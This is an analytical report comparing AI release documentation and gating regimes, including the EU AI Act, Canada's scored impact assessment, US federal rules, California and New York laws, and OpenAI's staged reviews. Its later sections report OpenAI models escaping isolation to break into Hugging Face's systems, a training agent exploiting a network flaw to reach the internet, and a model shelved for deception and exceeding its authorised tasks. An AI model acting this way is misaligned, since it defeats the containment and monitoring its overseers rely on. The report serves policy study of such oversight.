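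The EU's AI Act has detailed documentation requirements for the systems that it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. There are two ways into this category. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring and credit, while Annex I lists other EU laws on products, and AI that serves as a safety component in one of those products can also count as high-risk. (General-purpose models have separate duties.)

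The company that develops a high-risk system must write technical documentation showing that it complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which overlap heavily with the questions above. The law even uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data, which must explain where the data came from, how the company selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it. For testing, the company must describe the test data and the measures it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. It must give the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

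If a company intended its CV sorter for the smaller group as well, it would therefore have to report the 76% accuracy along with the 94%. The requirement to include all the reports also makes it harder to run ten tests and mention only the best.

Annex IV sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require an outside tester. The company must describe the hardware it intends the system to run on, but no item expressly calls for a test on that hardware. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as those that identify people at a distance. The maker of a CV sorter assesses its own work, though a regulator may later ask for the file. The amendments also let smaller companies provide the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission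 must design.

Article 10 of the Act sets a standard for the data itself. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes it as requiring data that is "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Those words matter a lot to an engineer, because hardly any large dataset is free of errors, but a company can at least argue that it did its best.

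To check results by ethnicity or disability, a company may need this information about the people in its data, but EU law restricts its use. The 2026 amendments let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developers must control who has access to the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU extended a similar permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. This removes one common reason for leaving the box on group accuracy empty.

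Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, rather than develop them, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire, with an automated tool, to help them. Much of this assessment will repeat work they already do. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, found that 22 of the 25 high-risk conditions they examined in Annex III would also require an assessment under data protection law. The amended Act lets organisations refer to or include the relevant parts of that earlier assessment instead of starting again.

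The EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market, but doesn't require it. A company that chooses to do so needs a plan, which *Article 60* defines as a document covering the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. Under Article 60(4), the company must submit the plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within thirty days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. An overworked authority could therefore approve a test without reading the plan. Participants have more direct protection. Article 61, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires their freely given consent after the company has told them about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience.

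Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The amendments extended it to many of the regulated products in Annex I. For other products, including machinery, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow such tests under its own framework.

The amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for the Annex III uses and by a year for products. They did not postpone Article 60, so companies can already run real-world tests under the Act, although the documentation duties have not started.

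| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on real-world testing |
| 2 December 2027 | Data, testing and documentation requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules are lenient on systems already on the market. If a company sells its first CV sorter in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without an Annex IV file until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve the system. The 2030 deadline ends this exemption for public authorities but not for private employers or banks.

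The EU's stated reasons for the delay include the lack of technical standards, which were supposed to tell companies how to comply in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. For now, each company has to decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data.

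## How answers are scored and tied to a release decision

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment converts a department's answers into points, and the total determines the department's duties. In the version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described in May 2026, each project gets a raw impact score for the risks of automating a decision and a mitigation score for what the department is doing about them.

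| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the project is under intense public scrutiny |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it is hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision it is |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Whether the effects on people are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information |
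| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Whether people can appeal |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

To get the impact level, the tool takes 15% off the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

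Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for fishing permits without an officer, and its answers add up to a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, which puts the project at Level III. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction. The deduction would lower its score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and move the project down to Level II, but with only 61 points the project would stay at Level III.

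A published form shows the deduction at work. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is the form that Canada's federal procurement department completed for an AI assistant to help staff clear a backlog of pay cases. It has a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 46. Taking 15% off 54 gives 45.9, so the numbers fit if the tool rounds to the nearest whole point. (PSPC used an earlier version of the form, with fewer mitigation points available.)

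Rounding can affect a project's level near a boundary. A score of 85 is 50.3% of 169, which falls between the published ceiling for Level II and the published floor for Level III. Assuming the tool also rounds percentages, the deduction changes the level only for projects with raw scores of roughly 44 to 50, 86 to 100 or 128 to 150. It can never lower a project by more than one level.

### What changes from one level to the next

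The directive that makes the form compulsory has a table of duties for each level. These are the main duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat text in force in late 2024.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
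| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof that staff completed them |
| Plan for when the system is down | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board |

For the fishing permits, the difference between 61 and 62 mitigation points is therefore large. At Level III, an officer must make the final decision on every application, and the department's top official must approve the system. At Level II, the software can refuse a permit by itself, and the directive doesn't require the top official's approval. The department still needs one expert reviewer and must give an explanation to anyone it refuses.

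Some duties don't depend on the score. Every department has to consult its lawyers at the concept stage, set up testing for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The score determines how much scrutiny a project gets and who has to approve it, but no score rules out release. A system that scores the maximum 169 points can still go ahead if two experts review it, a person makes the final decisions and the Treasury Board agrees. The directive also sets no minimum accuracy. At the top two levels, the approvers decide whether to release the system, but at the lower two, a department that has done its paperwork could launch without anyone formally deciding that the system was good enough.

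To close this gap, the Government of Canada proposed in a November 2024 draft that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve systems at Levels I and II. The draft also added accuracy to the pre-launch tests, which had mentioned only bias and other unfair influences on the outcome. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the same official sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes live. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments that took effect in June 2025 strengthened "senior-level accountability" and testing, which fits these proposals.

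### Where the points come from

Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed two of the officials who run the assessment. She reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Treasury Board team sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. The points reflect the judgement of knowledgeable people, which may be good, but they don't measure how often systems with a given feature harm someone.

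PSPC's form lists the points for each answer. The pay assistant got 4 points for connecting to other IT systems, 4 for using data from several sources, and 4 for needing data from a device connected to the internet or the telephone network. Five questions about the decision's effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests and on the environment added only 6 points in total, partly because the team rated four of the five effects as "little to no impact". It is hard to believe that these connections matter twice as much as the effects of the decision, though there is some sense in counting them, since each is another way for wrong data to get in or private data to get out.

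The fifth effect, on health and well-being, got 2 points because the team rated it "moderate". The team expected the assistant to take over repetitive tasks, reducing staff stress and increasing job satisfaction. So the project's risk score went up because of a benefit. The question covered the size of the impact but not whether it was good or bad, and nothing in the arithmetic could correct for that.

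Adding up points causes a more serious problem when a system is dangerous in one respect and ordinary in the others. The impact questions are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total. A project that got the worst possible marks on all of them and scored nothing elsewhere would be at Level II, "moderate impact". In practice it would score some points elsewhere, but it would need 34 to reach Level III. The directive describes the effects of Level IV decisions as often "irreversible and perpetual". A system that fits this description but uses simple, well-protected data from a single source could end up one or two levels lower. Setting a minimum level for the most serious answers would fix this. For instance, a project with a very high and irreversible impact on people's rights could start at Level III, whatever its other answers.

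The deduction has a similar weakness, because it applies to the whole raw score no matter which risks the department has reduced. A department could earn most of its mitigation points with privacy safeguards and a good appeals process, and the 15% would also come off the points it got for biased training data. It could also reach the 62 points it needs for the deduction without consulting anybody, because the 37 questions outside the consultation section are worth 67.

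The jump at 80% also gives departments odd incentives. A team with 61 points has a strong reason to find one more, and it will probably look for the easiest. A team with 40 points gets no deduction for adding ten more, and a team with 62 gets no larger deduction for adding any. If the deduction grew steadily with the mitigation score, say from nothing at zero to 15% at the maximum, every measure would increase it and no single point would matter much. A threshold does prevent a department from gradually lowering its level with a few token measures, but it would work better if the points reflected how well each measure worked.

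The deduction is most worrying at the boundary between Levels I and II. Suppose a project has a raw score of 48, or 28%. That puts it at Level II, so an outside expert has to review it. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and it drops to Level I, where there is no expert review. The department has then avoided the review because of its own description of its safeguards, which the expert would have checked.

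### Unknown answers

Under the form's instructions, departments should select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a team that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But on the risk questions a low score means low risk, so a risk that nobody has looked into counts as a small one.

In the fishing example, suppose the team discovered two of the risks by investigating, and each added 4 of the 90 points. A team with an identical system that didn't investigate wouldn't know the answers and would put down zero for both. Its raw score would be 82, or 49%, which is Level II even without mitigation, so the team that did more work would face stricter rules for the same software.

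An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instructions, for a form with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, included the same rule. There is a reasonable case for the rule early on, when a project is only an idea and the team can't know much about its data or users. If every unknown counted as the worst answer, nearly every project would start at Level III or IV. But this reasoning doesn't apply just before launch, when a missing answer means nobody has done the work. One option would be to keep the rule for the first version of the form and count unknowns as high risk in the second.

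The Government of Canada partly addressed this in the 2025 revision by adding the "unsure" option to the questions about representative and biased data, so readers of the published form can at least see where a team didn't know the answer. Many other questions still have no such option. On reversibility, for example, the choices run from "reversible" to "irreversible", and a team that followed the instructions without knowing the answer would presumably tick "reversible".

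### Filling in the form twice

The team uses the first of the two assessments, done at the start of design, to see which duties to plan for. The second is done just before launch, and the department publishes it as the final version.

Some questions cover plans at the design stage and completed work before launch. For example, the team first says whether it *will* compare the system's performance for different groups of clients, and later whether it *has*. The questions about consultation change in the same way. A team can therefore reach 62 mitigation points at the design stage with plans alone, and begin building a Level II system on the assumption that it will carry them all out.

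If it doesn't, the second form can raise the level late, perhaps weeks before the planned launch. If the permit team skipped one promised consultation, for example, its mitigation score would drop to 61 and its project would return to Level III. The team would then have to hire or assign officers to make the final decisions, run training courses, write a plan for outages and get approval from the head of the department. A conscientious team would hold the consultation after all, as it should, but it would also be tempted to describe some other conversation as a consultation or to answer a risk question too generously. The second form affects a launch most when the first one was wrong, which is also when a team has most reason to avoid finding the error.

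The department has to review the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people, or operate where conditions change quickly. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower a system's level, even if the department has carried out the duties for that level.

### Who checks the answers

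Wrong answers can produce the wrong impact level even when the tool adds up the score correctly. Expert reviewers are the main safeguard. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes questions on whether the department completed the form accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancies suggest a different impact level. A reviewer who follows it properly would catch the permit team's invented consultation. The checklist accompanies the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which came out in January 2025, almost six years after the directive took effect.

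Before 2023 this safeguard was much weaker. In their 2022 review of the directive, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Secretariat officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out that it didn't specify when the expert review had to happen or require departments to publish anything about it. A department could have complied by holding the review after launch and never disclosing it. The 2023 amendments closed both gaps.

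The 2022 review also shows that few projects reached this point, as departments had published only five assessments in the three years or so since the directive took effect. Bitar and colleagues suggest this was because the pandemic had diverted staff, the rules covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, and many departments may not have known about the directive. By August 2024, when Kaye wrote, the total had reached 22, nearly half from the immigration department. Possible penalties range from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the directive by 2022.

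Departments can't easily avoid the assessment by keeping a person involved in the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even if the system only provides information to the officer who makes it. PSPC wrote that its pay assistant would automate no decisions, but the project was still assessed and rated Level II.

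### The case for a score

Dawn Hall, one of the two officials Kaye interviewed, explained their main argument for scoring, which is that it ties the strictness of the rules for using a system to the system's risk. A government runs far too much software, some of it as simple as appointment reminders, for two experts and a committee of ministers to review every piece, so it needs a quick way to sort them. An earlier version of the form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, took at least 35 minutes to complete, though a team that investigated each answer would need far longer.

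Scoring also makes the sorting consistent, but only in the sense that the same answers always lead to the same level. A department can't get a lower level because its minister is in a hurry or because the reviewer likes the project. Since the points are fixed and the department publishes its answers, an outsider can check the result and dispute a particular answer. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, relies on these forms and their attachments to learn about the systems that process his clients' applications. In one case, they included an analysis showing that travel history and country of origin affected how a system categorised applicants.

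However, a system's score depends partly on who answers the questions. Benoit Deshaies, the other official, told Kaye that IT departments had often completed the early assessments, and that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may not be well equipped to do so. A programmer might rate the effects of a wrongly refused work permit as "brief" because the applicant can apply again, while an immigration lawyer would think of the job the applicant lost in the meantime. Deshaies and Hall found that assessments improved when departments included people from several disciplines.

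Raw scores from different years aren't comparable either. Canada's employment insurance programme has published assessments of two models that predict which claims need recalculating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one model lists a raw score of 30 and places the model at Level I. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the other lists a lower raw score, 27, but places the model at Level II, a higher risk level. The second form lacks some of the questions that the government added in 2023, so its maximum score was probably lower and 27 was a larger share of it.

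Kaye objects more broadly that such ratings can add risks if people misread them or if the guidance is poor, and that it is a mistake to reduce complicated legal ideas about fairness to a simple measure. A busy official who sees a precise-looking 45% next to "Level II" may not realise that the figure depends on a guess about reversibility and on one mitigation point.

### Gates that rely on judgement

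Microsoft's template doesn't produce a total score. The HEROS team sent its hospital system for extra review because it judged the uses to be sensitive. Reviewers can act on a single serious danger even if the other answers raise no concerns. They can also ask the team follow-up questions. If the HEROS team wrote that it didn't know how accurate the predictions were for emergency patients, a sensible reviewer would tell it to find out, whereas the instructions for Canada's scoring tool would have it choose the lowest-scoring answer and continue.

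The disadvantage is that a good outcome depends on the reviewers' skill and independence. Two reviewers may disagree about the same system, and a reviewer who works for the company may find it hard to delay an important product. Outsiders can't see the reasoning, so they can't tell whether a product passed because it was safe or because somebody senior wanted it to. The first stage is also a self-assessment, because the reviewers see only what the team flags or what the company's screening questions pick up.

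The US federal government uses a category instead of a score. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and meet other requirements such as monitoring and training. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

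With a single category, an agency can't move a system to a lower level by finding one more mitigation point, but it can argue that the system falls outside the category. An agency with a tool like PSPC's pay assistant could say that staff make the decisions and that the tool's output is only one of the things they consider, so it isn't a *principal* basis for those decisions. That argument fails in Canada, where providing information to the officer is enough for a tool to be covered. But a US system that counts as high-impact must go through full testing and assessment, while a Canadian system with serious effects could be placed at Level II because its data was simple.

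The US rule also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a required practice for a particular system, after explaining in writing why following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An emergency service might reasonably need a waiver if its current software was failing and the replacement hadn't finished testing. A written waiver is easier to challenge than a 15% deduction because it has an author and a stated reason. But the officer who writes it works for the agency that wants to use the system. In Canada in 2022, according to Bitar and colleagues, the government's chief information officer, who sits outside the department making the request, was responsible for granting exemptions.

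## What developers of the most capable models are asked before release

A company such as OpenAI decides for itself whether to release a new general-purpose model. The EU and California now require the company to explain that decision in writing, but neither requires it to get permission. The documents they require therefore have less formal power over a launch than Canada's form has at Levels III and IV, where someone outside the team must approve the system. The EU demands far more evidence than Canada, though, at least for the most powerful models.

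### The EU's documentation form

The usual way to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models is to sign a voluntary Code of Practice, though companies can also choose other methods, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.)

Most companies that sign the Code have to document their models along the lines of the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission (2025) published with it. The recommended lengths for the written answers add up to about 3,000 words. Some of the entries appear below, with who can receive each one. "Regulators" means the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and the national authorities. "Builders" are companies that make products using the model.

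| Subject | What the company enters | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable values) | A precise figure for the AI Office, a range for everyone else |
| Intended tasks | The uses it intends, or the uses it restricts | Regulators and builders |
| Data | How it obtained and selected the data | Regulators |
| Bias | Any methods it used to address bias in the training data | Regulators |
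| Compute | How many operations the training took | A precise figure for the AI Office, a rough one for national authorities |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used in training | Regulators |

The form has fields for the size and origin of the test data but none for test results or known limitations, so a company could complete it without revealing how often its model is wrong. The company may also list restricted uses instead of intended ones, so it never has to say what the model is good for.

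A vendor building the benefit-sorting tool from earlier on top of a general-purpose model would receive the model's name, the kinds of input it accepts, a general account of how the developer cleaned the data, and the licence terms. The vendor wouldn't learn what the developer did about bias, or how well the model reads handwriting. Under the Code, the vendor can ask for more if it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. But the developer's duty is to provide information, so it's unclear whether one that had never tested the model on handwriting would have to start.

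The documentation has to exist by the time the model goes on the EU market. Companies that build on the model get their share of it without a special request, while the AI Office sees only what it asks for. According to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, each request needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the office's work. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. A regulator may therefore never read a particular company's answers. In that case, any effect on engineering has to come from writing the answers or from complaints by companies that build on the model.

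### The EU's model report

The Safety and Security Model Report is much more demanding, but it applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread widely because the model is so capable. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The drafters expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

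In the report, the company describes the model's capabilities and typical behavior, the risks it found and how it tested for them, and the mitigations it added and their limits. The company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. It must then justify the release.

Several requirements are hard to satisfy with vague answers. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers entered and how the model responded, so it can't submit only the flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for many more. The company must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose testers have tried hard to draw out its full capabilities. Most unusually, it must describe the foreseeable conditions under which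 its justification would no longer hold. For instance, if the case for release depends on the model being unable to run software by itself, the company should write that down, and a later decision to let it run software should trigger a new assessment.

The Code also requires the company to divide each compulsory risk into measurable tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

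The company chooses the tiers and the margin and decides whether the model has passed. By contrast, a Canadian department can exaggerate its mitigation score but can't move the boundary between Levels II and III. The Code partly addresses this conflict of interest by requiring companies to allocate responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four jobs: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. As part of complying, a large company can give the monitoring job to an executive who doesn't also run research or products.

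The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later if it first provides an interim version with its justification. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before any official sees the test results. The company must update the report whenever something seriously undermines the justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. It need only publish a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

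Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement for models already on the market before the rules began starts a year later. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly work after release. A recall is also much less useful if people can download the model, because the company can't delete their copies.

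### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to give the public more information than the EU does, but to give the regulator less. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations). Much of the report is ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must report how far outside evaluators were involved too, but can comply by stating that they used none.

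The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, each in a separate conversation, would probably fall outside this definition. A developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing could also drop below the law's threshold for training compute.

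Two provisions of SB 53 might do more to change developers' behaviour than the report itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes their promises binding but also gives them a reason to promise little. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lawyer who has to approve a safety claim may well ask the engineers what test supports it.

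| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Builders, and regulators on request | Ready when the model goes on the market |
| EU model report | AI Office | By the same date, or up to 15 business days later |
| California transparency report | The public | Before or at release |
| California summary of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

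New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. The main difference from California's law is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which the other two states do not. A company that releases several models a year will release some of them between audits, so the audits will probably be more useful for checking whether it follows its own procedures than for judging a particular model before launch.

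Companies can cover several of these laws with one document. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses "systemic" risk to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. Companies can also start from a model text, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer. This saves work but also makes it easier to produce a respectable framework without much thought.

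### How a safety case differs from a form

A developer making a safety case has to argue from evidence that going ahead is acceptable, rather than answer questions that somebody else chose, as it would on a form. The argument fails if any necessary step fails.

Suppose a form includes the questions "Do you block dangerous requests?" and "Do you monitor accounts for misuse?" The developer answers yes to both. In a safety case, it would start from a claim, for example that releasing the model won't help many people carry out cyberattacks, and then support it. Say that in testing the filter blocks 98% of 10,000 attempts at misuse, leaving 200, and the monitoring system usually catches 90% of misuse. The developer concludes that about 20 attempts would succeed unnoticed. (These figures are invented.)

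That conclusion depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If attackers beat the filter by disguising an attack as a school exercise, the same disguise may work on the monitoring system, and nearly all 200 attempts could get through even though both answers on the form would still be true. To defend the claim, the developer would have to run the monitoring system on the attempts that beat the filter.

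Whoever writes a form has to anticipate each problem it asks about before the system exists. A safety case requires the developer to look for weak steps in its own argument that the system is safe, and gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. The justification in the EU's model report works similarly, although the report also has fixed headings like a form.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. This sort of assumption can be harder to spot in a long argument than in a short form.

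AI developers haven't reached even the standard that the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to meet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict. This makes a full safety case harder to write for an AI model than for an aircraft, whose engineers can list the parts that might catch fire.

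### Reviews before release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, summarises what happens at each stage.

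During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment and monitors it, because the company doesn't yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, testers check whether it tries to get around security restrictions. They also replay records of real programming tasks to see how it tends to behave. This review matters because a model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

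Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the model, and publishes the results in a "system card", which is similar to a model card but longer. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Staff review the warnings that the monitoring system produced during several weeks of internal use, as evidence for the release decision.

OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident that a release questionnaire would probably have missed. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main one was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so no release would have triggered the questionnaire. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned eighteen months earlier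 that pre-deployment testing does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. California's quarterly summaries address the same problem to a limited extent.

On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Had a form asked the day before whether the training environment was cut off from the internet, the team would presumably have answered yes in good faith. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the connection within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the task took about another two and a half hours. In response to what the monitoring found, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and made a substantial engineering change, adding two independent layers of blocking.

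### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's framework allows work on a model to continue after some bad results. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for its release.

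On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

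OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product because the model didn't meet the company's standard, which is good evidence that an internal release standard can stop a launch. The decision isn't unique. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review. Those requests are about the closest example in the public record on OpenAI of written questions affecting a release, and they came from people with the power to withhold approval.

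The Astra case is much weaker evidence about questionnaires. The news reports credit tests, and there is no sign that a questionnaire prompted them. To credit a form, we would have to know what OpenAI's engineers would have tested without it. After the Hugging Face break-in, they hardly needed a reminder to check whether a model stays within its authority. The case also became public because the gate worked. If another model failed a similar test and a senior person approved it anyway, outsiders might never hear about it.

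It is also hard to tell how well the gate worked. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem, so a convincing retest would need tests the developers hadn't seen.

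### Who should check the answers

Companies have reasonable arguments for reporting on themselves. Their answers may include trade secrets, such as how they select training data, and a precise description of a safeguard would help people who want to defeat it. For these reasons, the EU's form gives the AI Office exact figures and most other readers ranges, and anyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety if they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original.

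The other argument for having the company's own staff do the testing is speed, since they already know how the model works and can start while it is still in training. OpenAI planned one Astra release for October and put out another in November, so an outside assessor who needed two months would have been examining a model that was already out of date.

But these arguments are about how to arrange outside checks, and they don't make self-reported answers more reliable. The company still chooses its own tests, and even honest people who have spent a year on a model are likely to interpret a borderline result generously. Confidentiality makes this worse because fewer people can see an answer and notice that it is wrong.

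The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several proposals for outside checks, including audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, and a government body that approves systems before release. It warns that a badly designed system of checks could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

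The most promising answer to the confidentiality problem is to have assessors work on site, where they can see confidential material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Being on site while a model is still in development also lets assessors begin earlier, which helps with speed. However, OpenAI set up the arrangement voluntarily, so the assessors depend on its continued goodwill and have some reason to be tactful.

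A legal duty would remove part of that pressure, and OpenAI itself supports one. It has called for mandatory national safety rules and backs Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. In the EU, the European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

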